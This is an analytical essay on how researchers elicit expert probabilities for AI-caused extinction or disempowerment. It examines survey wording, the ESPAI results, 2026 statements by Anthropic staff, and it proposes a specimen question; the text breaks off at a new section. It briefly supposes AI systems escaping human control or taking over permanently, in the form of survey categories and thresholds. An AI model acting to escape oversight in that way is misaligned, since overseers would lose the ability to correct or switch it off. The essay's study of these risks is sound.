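# Eliciting probabilities for extreme AI outcomes from experts

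## What is being asked, and why it is hard to answer

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting people who know a subject to state their beliefs about it as probabilities. Governments and engineers use it when they need a number to make a decision and nobody has the data to compute one. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, the engineer Granger Morgan describes it as seeking "carefully reasoned judgments from experts about an uncertain quantity or process", and warns against using it as a cheap replacement for doing the science.

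Over the past decade, researchers have repeatedly asked AI scientists, forecasters and members of the public how likely artificial intelligence is to cause human extinction or something about as bad. Such a result is a tail outcome, meaning it lies at the far end of the range of possibilities. It would be very severe, and most people consider it improbable.

### The "more than 10%" of September 2026

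On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. He wrote on X that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate as ">10% within the next decade". Their colleague Samuel Marks added that AI developers think their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed the three statements together.

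Two days later, Coxon's post had passed 150 million views (Forlini, 2026, *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*). Gaydio reported that the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for a multinational treaty on AI. Much of the argument was about motive. Anthropic was weeks from selling shares to the public. GDN Online reported that the computer scientist Wendy Hall was shocked by the posts but thought some of it could be "PR and marketing".

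Hubinger's sentence leaves much unspecified. The event is the clearest part, since "all humans" is about as definite as an outcome gets. Marks's parenthesis is much less definite, and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction*, asked what outcomes are similarly bad to human extinction.

Coxon was talking about roughly the next four years and Hubinger about the next ten, but the two horizons were soon confused. In *Stop trusting the extinction math*, Shendruk (2026) quoted Hubinger accurately but a few lines later restated his figure as the chance that AI destroys us by 2030. If the risk is the same every year, 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, while 10% over four years is about 2.6% a year.

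The size of the number is also unclear, because ">10%" gives only a lower bound. Someone could honestly write it whether their estimate was 11% or 60%. Rowe and Beard (2018), in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments*, had warned that journalists and policymakers tend to convert ranges and bounds into single estimates, sometimes by using the bound itself. This happened to the ">10%" figure within a day, when the headline of Maxwell (2026), *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, dropped the "more than".

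The summary of Maxwell's article also attached a condition, "without proper safeguards", that Hubinger had not stated. In the fuller text given in Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*, he wrote that he thinks the risk from present models is low. He worries about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. So a reader might take the 10% as the chance of extinction if superintelligence arrives, or as the overall chance, including the possibility that it never arrives. If superintelligence had a 50% chance of arriving within the decade, and were the only route to extinction, a 10% overall chance would mean a 20% chance given arrival. It is also unclear how much prevention Hubinger assumed. Rowe and Beard point out that people who overestimate the risk of a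 catastrophe may work harder to avert it, and so make it less likely.

Finally, Hubinger did not explain how AI would kill everyone or how he arrived at 10%. He didn't have to in a social media post, but the omission affects how people interpret his estimate. Valentine (2026) argues in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"* that most listeners assume an expert's percentage came from a well-understood procedure, because the percentages they usually see (rain forecasts, surgery odds, polls) do. He compares this to a financial adviser who tells you your portfolio has a 0.05% chance of going bust and later admits to having guessed, which would make you angry even if the guess was sincere.

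By contrast, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, described in Harford (2026), *The problem with P(doom)*, specifies most of what is being forecast. Its forecasters are AI systems, which one may distrust. They estimate the chance that AI causes losses of fixed sizes, the largest being the death of 10% of the world's population. They put the chance of a loss on that scale below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

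### p(doom)

The popular name for numbers like Hubinger's is p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes it as a best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and notes that people disagree about what counts. Some mean only human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity losing control over society.

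People compare experts' estimates even though the experts were not all answering the same question. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, says 10% to 20%, and told CNN in August 2026 that anyone giving such estimates is reporting a "gut feeling". In 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, but that outcome might not involve anyone dying.

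One person can give several estimates that could each pass as their p(doom). Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment research at OpenAI, put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at 10 to 20% (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*). That same year he separately gave 22% for an AI takeover of any kind, 20% for most humans dying within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years. He asked readers to treat these numbers as having half a significant figure, but the largest is more than double the smallest because they measure different outcomes.

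In September 2026 Christiano spoke up again, this time about a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, presented this as support for a warning about extinction. Christiano had written that most people could die if we lose control, which describes a possible outcome, and one short of extinction.

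### Counting, modelling and believing

One way to estimate a probability is to count how often something happened in similar cases. A car insurer, for example, sets a driver's premium based on how many similar drivers crashed. Statisticians call this comparison group a reference class. There is never one correct class, but the choice is fairly harmless for car accidents. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* suggests that switching datasets might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate.

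A percentage can also come from a model, even for an event nobody has observed. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, from which they can estimate how often impacts of a given energy occur and extrapolate to larger ones that nobody has seen. Rowe and Beard quote a result of this kind, a 1 in 10 million chance per year of an extinction-level impact. Nuclear engineers similarly measure how often pumps and valves fail, then combine those rates along each sequence of failures that could melt a reactor core. The models may be wrong, but a critic can inspect their steps and point to the faulty one.

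When nobody can estimate a probability by counting past cases or building a model, the number can only express a degree of belief, which is how confident a person is given what they know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* covers both this reading and the frequency reading. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* treats every p(doom) as a degree of belief and compares it to saying there is a 50% chance that a meeting will waste your time. That number describes your own confidence and doesn't come from a table of past meetings.

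The rules of probability still require a person's estimates to be consistent with each other, but consistent estimates can be very wrong. For example, someone who gives extinction by 2036 a 10% chance must give no extinction by then a 90% chance, and cannot give extinction by 2030 more than 10%.

A one-off event can still have a useful probability. The blog post *how do we make uncertainty usable* observes that a particular company cannot go bankrupt often enough to yield a frequency, yet investors price the possibility. The analogy is limited, because investors can study thousands of other bankruptcies and later find out whether they were right. Rowe and Beard report that almost everyone who studies existential risk accepts reading such probabilities as degrees of belief, for want of an alternative.

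Beliefs are supposed to change with evidence, and Bayes' theorem gives the rule. In its simplest form:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the hypothesis is true ÷ chance of it if the hypothesis is false)

Suppose two researchers see the same worrying test result and agree that it is three times as likely in a world headed for AI catastrophe as in one that isn't. The researcher who started at 1% should now be at about 3%, and the one who started at 30% should be at about 56%. Both have updated correctly, but their estimates are still far apart. The post *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* explains that with asteroids, enough data will outweigh any starting point, but argues that data cannot do this for catastrophes without precedent, so those estimates still depend on the starting point.

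CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, compares the situation to rolling a die after seeing only three of its faces, one with a star and two blank. The chance of rolling a star is between 1 in 6 and 4 in 6, depending on the unseen faces. Part of your uncertainty is about the roll, and part is ignorance of the die. Someone who answers "a third" has combined both in one number, and listeners can't tell how much each contributed.

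### Why AI is harder than asteroids or reactors

Human extinction has never happened, so we can't estimate its probability from how often it has occurred. This is true of extinction by asteroid too, but there we can use small impacts to estimate the frequency of large ones. The comparisons proposed for AI are animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, all of which are much weaker guides. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects that none of them tells us whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is where most of the uncertainty lies. I think that objection is right about the numbers, though the essay allows that past breakthroughs and disasters can teach us something qualitative. Rowe and Beard also note that we will tend to underestimate how frequent catastrophes that leave no observers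 are, because nobody is left to record them.

People also disagree about how AI would cause an extreme outcome. Benthall uses a standard formula from risk analysis, R = H × E × V, in which risk is the hazard, times what is exposed to it, times how vulnerable the exposed thing is. He complains that, while the hazard from an asteroid is a rock of known size, the hazard from AI is just "AI", a term too vague to estimate anything about. Among those who try to be more specific, some focus on people using AI as a weapon and others on AI systems escaping human control, and the second group disagrees about whether an AI would want anything. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls objecting in January 2025 that an AI would need wants in order to want to kill us. He now counts his arguments from that time among the ones that occur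 to everybody first and have well-known replies. He remains very unsure how worried to be.

Probabilities are hard to estimate even for nuclear war, where the weapons exist, their effects are well known, and historians have near misses to study. Rowe and Beard quote one estimate of the annual probability of accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 0.001% to 7%, a 7,000-fold range.

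Finally, there is no good way to score the answers. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose work on forecasting Harford recounts, held experts accountable by tying each forecast to an objective outcome, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford calls this "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of all humans. In principle, the odds at which someone would bet reveal their degree of belief, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* point out that this cannot work if no one can verify the event, and no one would be left to verify human extinction. As long as anyone is around to check the forecasts, extinction has not happened, so whoever gave it the lowest probability looks best.

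### What an elicitor has to decide

Three large projects have tried to collect these beliefs carefully. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, surveys authors who publish at leading AI venues. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, had subject experts debate superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate short-run forecasts. The same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, repeatedly surveys experts, superforecasters and the public.

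Reading their results takes a few terms:

- Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and what happens. If a forecaster says "10% chance of rain" on a hundred days, it should rain on about ten of them.
- The median is the middle answer and the mean is the average. If five people answer 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% and 92%, the median is 2% and the mean is 20%.
- A framing effect is a change in answers that comes from how someone puts the question, with the content held fixed. If a group says "5%" when asked for a percentage and "1 in 10,000" when asked for odds on the same event, that is a framing effect.

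How accurate an answer must be depends on its use. Rowe and Beard distinguish three uses: predicting a catastrophe requires an accurate figure, ranking risks requires only their order, and coordinating people may require only a rough bound that everybody accepts. Hubinger's "more than 10%" might be enough for coordination, but it would be too imprecise for a cost-benefit analysis, where small differences matter. Gowers remarks, for example, that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save over eight million lives in expectation. Some critics, in the essay on policy and elsewhere, argue that governments should not use such numbers at all.

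Before any of this comes a question that Morgan's paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* raises, namely whether a topic has experts whose knowledge supports predictions. For AI extinction that is itself in dispute. An elicitor who goes ahead anyway faces these decisions, roughly in this order:

1. What exactly is the outcome, and by when?
2. On what scale do people answer, and with which categories?
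3. Whom to ask?
4. How to train them, and how to test their calibration on questions that do resolve?
5. Whether to split the question into steps or causes.
6. Which scenarios, if any, to have them assume.
7. Whether to let them argue with each other, and how to combine what they say.
8. How to judge answers that events may never settle, and how much weight a decision can put on them.

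## Defining the outcome: "extremely bad", extinction, disempowerment

Most of the percentages that newspapers attribute to "AI researchers" come from two kinds of question in ESPAI, neither of which is about extinction alone. AI Impacts put both to the 2,778 authors who took part in October 2023.

One question, the five-category question, concerns the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) gives the full wording, which begins "Assume for the purpose of this question that HLMI will at some point exist" and then asks how positive or negative the "overall impact" on humanity will be "in the long run". Respondents divide 100% among five kinds of impact. The table combines that post's averages for 2022 with the 2023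 results from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Kind of impact | Mean, 2022 | Mean, 2023 | Median, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 24% | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 26% | 29% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 18% | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 17% | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 14% | 9% | 5% |

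The last row, the one that makes the news, has a median of 5%. That is the middle respondent's probability for the worst category, and AI Impacts warns against reading it as the share of researchers who expect a disaster. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 38% of respondents gave that category a probability of 10% or more, and one in ten gave it 25% or more. Most respondents (64%) gave some probability to both extremes.

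The other kind is the direct extinction question, which came at the end of the survey. Each respondent saw one of three versions, picked at random. All three asked for the probability of something "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the general version, the cause was "future AI advances". In the loss-of-control version, it was "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The 100-year version was the general one with "within the next 100 years" added.

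| Version, 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean | Standard deviation | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 23 points | 47% |
| Loss of control | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 26 points | 51% |
| 100-year | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 41% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these figures. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods, lead researcher Katja Grace points out that all four questions got medians of 5% or 10%, and concludes that a median of at least 5% is robust to the wording. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz put the same results under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions". Two checks help to decide between these views, both based on the rule that an outcome cannot be more probable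 than a broader outcome that includes it.

### Loss of control got a higher number than AI as a whole

Human extinction caused by a failure to control advanced AI systems is one kind of extinction caused by AI advances. AI could also kill everyone while doing exactly what its user wanted, for example by helping a terrorist build a virus. So nobody should give extinction from loss of control a higher probability than extinction from AI advances in general. If no individual does, the group's median and mean can't be higher either.

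They were higher. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version, but AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the groups should differ only by luck. The standard deviations tell us how much luck to expect. Dividing the gap between the means by its standard error gives

z = (19.4 − 16.2) ÷ √(23²/1,321 + 26²/661) = 3.2 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 2.7

If the wording made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 0.7% of the time. In 2022, the same two versions had means of 15.7% and 20.5%. That gap is larger, but only 149 and 162 people answered, so z is about 1.8, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8% of the time. Weighting each year's gap by its precision gives a combined gap of about 3.5 points and a z of 3.2, which chance alone would rarely produce.

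The three-point effect is about an eighth of the standard deviation, so the wording changed the average answer by much less than researchers' answers differ from one another. A small share of respondents could account for it. If the wording led one in twenty to say 70% instead of 6%, and everyone else's answers stayed the same, the mean would rise by 3.2 points.

The doubling of the median, from 5% to 10%, is mostly a product of rounding. People asked for a small percentage tend to write 1%, 5% or 10%. In the general version, 47% of respondents wrote 10% or more, and since the median was 5%, at most about 3% can have answered between 5% and 10%. With so few answers in between, the median jumps from 5% to 10% once half the group writes 10% or more. In the loss-of-control version 51% did, so a difference of four percentage points was enough to double the median.

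Rounding doesn't explain the gap in means, though, because both groups presumably rounded in the same way. A likelier cause is that "loss of control" describes how the outcome would happen in more detail than "AI advances" does. Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more probable, but it can make the prediction easier to picture, and people often judge the detailed version to be likelier. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named this the conjunction fallacy. In one of their experiments, people who estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing a flood that drowns more than a thousand people gave a higher number than people who estimated the chance of such a flood anywhere in North America, from any cause. The second estimate should have been at least as high, because it covers every flood included in the first. The loss-of-control wording may raise estimates in the same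 way, by supplying a cause that makes the outcome easier to picture.

Respondents may also have interpreted the wording in different ways. The loss-of-control sentence is long, and a hurried reader could take "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the event to estimate and miss the mention of extinction. Another might take the inability as given and estimate how often it would end in catastrophe. Either misreading would raise the estimate. A few respondents may also have taken "AI advances" to mean the technology acting by itself and "human inability" to mean that people were at fault. In that case, neither version contains the other, and the result is not incoherent.

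ESPAI's data can't separate these explanations, but an elicitor could test them. If a specific story raises people's estimates, naming a different route, such as a terrorist's virus, should also produce a higher number than the general question does. If people misread the question, that should show up when they answer aloud. According to AI Impacts, the survey team did have test respondents talk through what they thought the questions meant. The most direct remedy is to ask the same person both the general and the loss-of-control versions on the same page, where most people would notice if they had given loss of control a higher probability than the general outcome.

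This result also complicates AI Impacts' defence. AI Impacts reasons that if some people give at least 5% to such an outcome within a century, and others give at least 5% to a more specific version of the problem, then the group as a whole must give at least 5% to AI causing such an outcome at any time and by any route. This is a valid use of the part-and-whole rule, but the same reasoning applied to the loss-of-control median gives at least 10% for AI as a whole, and the people who answered that question directly said 5%. The answers therefore support a claim of "at least 5%", which every version meets, but not a claim of "about 5%".

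The mean for the 100-year version is 1.8 percentage points lower than the mean with no time limit, as it should be, because extinction within a century is part of extinction at any time. But the difference is oddly small. If the danger were the same every year, a 5% chance over one century would become about 23% over five, and the chance with no time limit would approach certainty. Respondents gave the next hundred years nearly 90% of the probability they gave to all of time. Perhaps they think the danger comes when machines first overtake people and fades afterwards, which would be reasonable, or perhaps they barely noticed the five extra words that set the time limit.

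### "Extremely bad" got a lower number than extinction or disempowerment

The second check compares the two kinds of question. "Extremely bad" should be the wider category because it includes extinction, permanent disempowerment and any other catastrophe a respondent considers bad enough. Respondents also answer the five-category question on the assumption that HLMI will exist, which should raise the estimates of those who think AI is dangerous mainly once it is that capable. Yet the mean probability for "extremely bad" in 2023 was 9%, compared with 16.2% for the general extinction question.

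Chance can't account for the 7.2-point gap. Answers between 0 and 100% that average 9% can't have a standard deviation above about 29 points, and even at that maximum the gap is about six standard errors wide.

The medians agree, at 5% each, so the disagreement comes from people with higher estimates. Someone who believes that extinction is 40% likely can write 40 in answer to the direct question, but in the five-category question they have to take those 40 points away from four other outcomes that also seem plausible. Partition dependence, people's tendency to shift their probabilities towards an equal share for each category, would have a similar effect, because an equal share is 20% among five categories but 50% between yes and no. The direct question's position in the survey may matter too, because respondents had spent about a quarter of an hour thinking about advanced AI by the time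 they reached it.

The category may also not be wider after all. A researcher who expects AI systems to make all the important decisions while people live comfortably might call that outcome "on balance bad", or even good, and still count it as permanent and severe disempowerment. AI that falls short of HLMI could also cause a catastrophe, which would count under the direct question but not under a question about the effects of HLMI. Both readings are coherent, so the lower mean doesn't prove that respondents made an error. It does show that the two questions measure different things and can't be used interchangeably.

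Whether researchers seem to have become much less worried between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT took off, depends on the question. The mean for "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents giving it 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. Over the same period, the mean for the general extinction question barely changed, going from 15.7% to 16.2%. AI Impacts had also widened the pool from two publication venues to six and, as it notes, changed the order and flow of the questions. The wider pool probably didn't cause the fall in the "extremely bad" figures, since Grace and colleagues found that respondents from the two original venues had very similar opinions to the full sample. Nobody has shown whether the new question order contributed to it.

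The argument from robustness is therefore weaker than it first appears. The median was 5% on questions whose means ranged from 9% to 16%, and where the share of respondents answering 10% or more ranged from 38% to 47%. The median is safe to quote because it stayed the same despite these differences, but its stability is weak evidence that people gave the same answer each time.

### What "e.g." and "similarly" let in

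"Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" gives extinction as an example but sets no lower limit. One respondent might include a nuclear war that kills a billion people, or a dictatorship that AI surveillance makes permanent, while another might count only the death of everyone and put the dictatorship under "on balance bad". Other answers in the survey suggest that researchers worry about such outcomes. Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years, and 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

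The direct question is more precise, but respondents must decide which kinds of disempowerment are "similarly" permanent and severe to extinction. Permanence is fairly clear, if hard to predict, but severity is unclear because people disagree about how bad it would be to live well under the rule of machines that nobody can overrule. A researcher who gives 1% to everyone dying and 15% to that comfortable outcome would answer 1% if they think comfort disqualifies it and 16% if they don't. The survey records only the total, so a reader who sees 16% can't tell that extinction makes up a sixteenth of it.

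In a March 2023 AI Impacts post, Grace was fairly confident that a lot of the "extremely bad" category was "pointing at human extinction levels of disaster". Her evidence was that the direct questions, which AI Impacts had added in 2022 partly as a check, had medians of 5% and 10%, close to the 5% for "extremely bad". But the direct questions and the "extremely bad" category both include outcomes in which people survive, so the similar medians don't show how many respondents were thinking of extinction.

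By October 2025 Grace had conceded that it "isn't clear how much probability participants place on literal extinction" as opposed to severe disempowerment and other extremely bad scenarios. AI Impacts lists this among the survey's most serious limitations. Grace adds that there is some evidence that the fraction placed on extinction is low. Some respondents used the free-text boxes to write about risks other than extinction, and several of them described similarly bad or disempowering outcomes. In her experience, AI researchers also tend to express more concern about things other than extinction. This evidence is thin, since people who write comments may be unusual and their comments don't give probabilities, but nothing in the survey points the other way.

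Grace explains that AI Impacts deliberately used broad wording because it wanted to know about scenarios that amount to the end of humanity, whether or not everyone dies. That may be the right question for someone deciding how much to spend on safety research, but the result can mislead when it is shortened. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines in January 2024 said researchers see a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. A respondent's probability for extinction alone can't exceed the one they gave for extinction or disempowerment, but the survey doesn't show how much lower it might be. Grace adds that the word "extinction" may bring to mind different causes from "disempowerment", so the shortened version could also mislead people about what to guard against.

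### Whether the questions presuppose a catastrophe

Some researchers object to the questions themselves. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading it. He told Scientific American that many of the questions were written from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected especially to telling respondents to assume that HLMI will be built, which not every researcher accepts, and thought that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it. He complained that the survey invited speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism or what the hypothetical AI could do and when.

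Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask about that, though not only about that. In the later AI Impacts post she adds that people have often assumed that nobody working in AI worries about extinction, and that even rough guesses are enough to refute this. She also points out that half the respondents had answered questions about misinformation, inequality and other everyday harms before the survey mentioned extinction.

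Dietterich is right that the five-category question is conditional on HLMI, and quoting its 5% without that condition misreports it. But the condition doesn't explain the high numbers, since the direct extinction question doesn't assume HLMI and its answers were higher. The five-category question also includes an extremely good outcome, which respondents gave more than twice the probability of the extremely bad one on average. Van Erven's point is harder to answer. Without a specified mechanism, two people who both say 5% may be imagining unrelated events. Yet the comparison between the general and loss-of-control versions suggests that specifying a mechanism changes the answer by itself, so adding one would make the question leading unless the elicitor asked about several mechanisms side by side.

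Surveyors can also avoid presupposing anything by leaving the subject open. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" It presents the result as "a very different story" from researchers fixated on existential threats, and its full title adds that the survey suggests researchers aren't concerned.

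The answers to that question don't support such a strong conclusion. Someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still name misinformation as the biggest worry, because misinformation is already here and extinction may never come. Similarly, the scenario that the largest share of ESPAI's respondents (86%) thought deserved substantial or extreme concern was the spread of false information, while the same group gave medians of 5% and 10% to extinction or disempowerment. People tend to answer an open question with what comes to mind first, so we should expect their answers about a tail outcome to differ from the probabilities they give when asked about it directly.

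### Other places to draw the line

Other surveys have defined the outcome differently, and the 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) collects several of them.

Zhang and colleagues used ESPAI's five categories in a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, published in 2022. The median for "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" was 2%, whereas ESPAI's was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The samples were similar, since Zhang and colleagues contacted people who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, the two conferences ESPAI drew on before 2023. Given how people round, the difference between 2% and 5% could reflect a modest shift in opinion. But because it appeared even with identical wording, it is a reason not to read much into small differences between surveys with different definitions.

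In 2022 Michael and colleagues asked researchers in computational linguistics whether it is plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Of the 327 who took part, 36% agreed. Nuclear war is easier to picture than an "extremely bad" outcome. Most people would survive some versions of it, so this threshold is probably lower than extinction. The result is hard to compare with the others because "plausible" isn't a probability. One person might use it for anything above 1% and another for anything above 20%.

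The XPT asked about extinction by 2100, not disempowerment. Its AI experts gave a median of 3%, and its superforecasters gave 0.38%. The experts' median appears lower than ESPAI's 5%, as expected with a narrower definition, but there were so few experts that its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 10%. The tournament also differed from ESPAI in its participants, its horizon and the amount of debate beforehand, any of which could have affected the result. Measuring the effect of the definition would require a randomised comparison like the one ESPAI used for loss of control, most obviously between the direct question and a version without the words about disempowerment. The 2023 survey did not include such a version.

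Another approach is to set a threshold in deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports on LEAP, uses a catastrophe that kills 10% of the world's population. That is over 800 million people, and survivors could in principle establish whether it had happened. But this outcome is different from extinction. It includes an engineered pandemic from which civilisation recovers within decades, and excludes a permanent, bloodless takeover. Christiano's estimates show that one person can give the two kinds of event very different probabilities.

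Monetary thresholds are even easier to check. They suit frauds, outages and cyberattacks, for which insurers already add up losses. They stop making sense for outcomes as extreme as human extinction, because putting a price on a loss requires people who could pay to avoid it and would survive it.

### A 69-year gap between tasks and jobs

ESPAI contains a much larger inconsistency of the same kind, in its questions about when AI will overtake people. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls HLMI. Others estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, which it calls full automation of labour. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do all tasks should be able to do all occupations. Yet the combined forecasts in 2023 gave a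 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The gap exceeded sixty years in 2016 and 2022 as well.

Grace and colleagues say that they don't know why. They note that only people asked the HLMI question were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, and that respondents to the occupations question had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then tried to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. After that exercise, "all occupations" means the hardest job you can think of. From testing the questions, they suspect that some people also considered physical work only when asked about jobs, or estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite being told to consider only feasibility.

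Respondents also estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it. Extrapolating from those answers, Grace and colleagues got a median of 19 years to human level, which is much closer to the 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 for full automation. This is some reason to prefer the HLMI answer, but it isn't decisive, because each person's estimate covered only one field and the method ignores any acceleration.

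Even the HLMI forecast depends on whether the survey fixes the dates or the probabilities. Half the respondents gave a probability for each of several dates, and the other half gave a date for each of several probabilities. The 50% point was 34 years away in the first group's answers and 17 years away in the second's, though both groups were asked about the same event. Grace and colleagues average the two because they can't tell which is more accurate.

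The extinction questions closely parallel the timeline questions. In both cases, two descriptions of nearly the same event made people think of different examples, which changed their answers. Thinking of surgeons led to later dates, and thinking of losing control perhaps led to higher risk estimates. The timeline gap is easier to notice because 2047 and 2116 are obviously far apart, while 16% and 19% look similar.

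### Newer surveys

In October 2025, AI Impacts described the results of the 2024 ESPAI as "coming soon", but it had still not published them by June 2026. The latest figures from the series were therefore those from 2023. They were almost three years old, and respondents had formed their opinions when models were far weaker than today's.

In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. We can't infer probabilities from this policy preference. Someone who gives extinction a 1% chance may want to slow down because they find that risk intolerable, while someone who gives it a 20% chance may want to press on because they expect a rival to get there first.

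This result and ESPAI's figures on pace come from different questions. In 2023, 35% of ESPAI respondents preferred slower progress, 38% preferred faster, and the rest were content with the current speed. Grace and colleagues had asked which rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming that any change affects every project equally. Favouring a slowdown as policy is different because one country or company might have to slow down alone. Opinion may well have shifted a long way since 2023, but comparing these two results can't establish by how much.

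### A specimen question

The problems above mostly come from things that the wording leaves to the respondent. A question that settles them might read:

> Assume that, before 1 January 2050, machines become able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, whether or not anyone uses them to do so. What is the probability that the number of living humans falls below 5,000 before 1 January 2100, and that this would not have happened without the actions of AI systems or the help they gave to people?

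The event is the death of nearly everyone. The threshold of 5,000 survivors means respondents don't have to decide whether a few survivors would matter, and any similar number would work. The cause can be AI systems acting against people's wishes or people using AI as a weapon. The time horizon ends on a fixed date, so respondents who expect HLMI at different times still answer about the same period.

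Some researchers doubt that HLMI will ever exist, so the question asks them to assume it will. Otherwise, their answers would mix that doubt with their view of the danger. The answer is therefore a conditional probability, not an overall risk. To calculate the overall risk, the elicitor also has to ask how likely HLMI is to exist and how likely the outcome is if it doesn't. Someone who gives 60% to HLMI existing, 8% to the outcome if it does and 1% if it doesn't has an overall estimate of 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 1% = 5.2%.

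Disempowerment needs a separate question with its own threshold. The threshold could be that, for at least twenty years, no group of people has been able to switch off, replace or overrule the AI systems that control most of the world's food, energy and weapons. Respondents who find this outcome tolerable can still estimate its probability, because they don't have to judge whether it is as severe as extinction.

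Researchers can use a last item to ask experts how much of the extinction probability comes from AI systems that nobody could control. This item should appear directly below the main question, with a reminder that its answer cannot be larger than the answer to the main question.

The wording about cause is still the weakest part. Suppose two countries fight a nuclear war over who gets to build advanced AI first. The war doesn't count because no AI system acted or helped, although many people would say that AI caused it. If an AI system had given one side bad advice about the other's intentions, the war might count, depending on whether it would have happened anyway. Interviews in which people answer aloud are a good way to find such cases before the survey goes out, and the instructions should then state whether each one counts.

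## Choosing the response scale and the categories

In most surveys, respondents enter their answer as a percentage. In one experiment, the median answer fell by a factor of 750,000 when respondents gave odds instead and saw some rare events for comparison. None of the wording effects in ESPAI is nearly as large.

### 5% or 1 in 15 million

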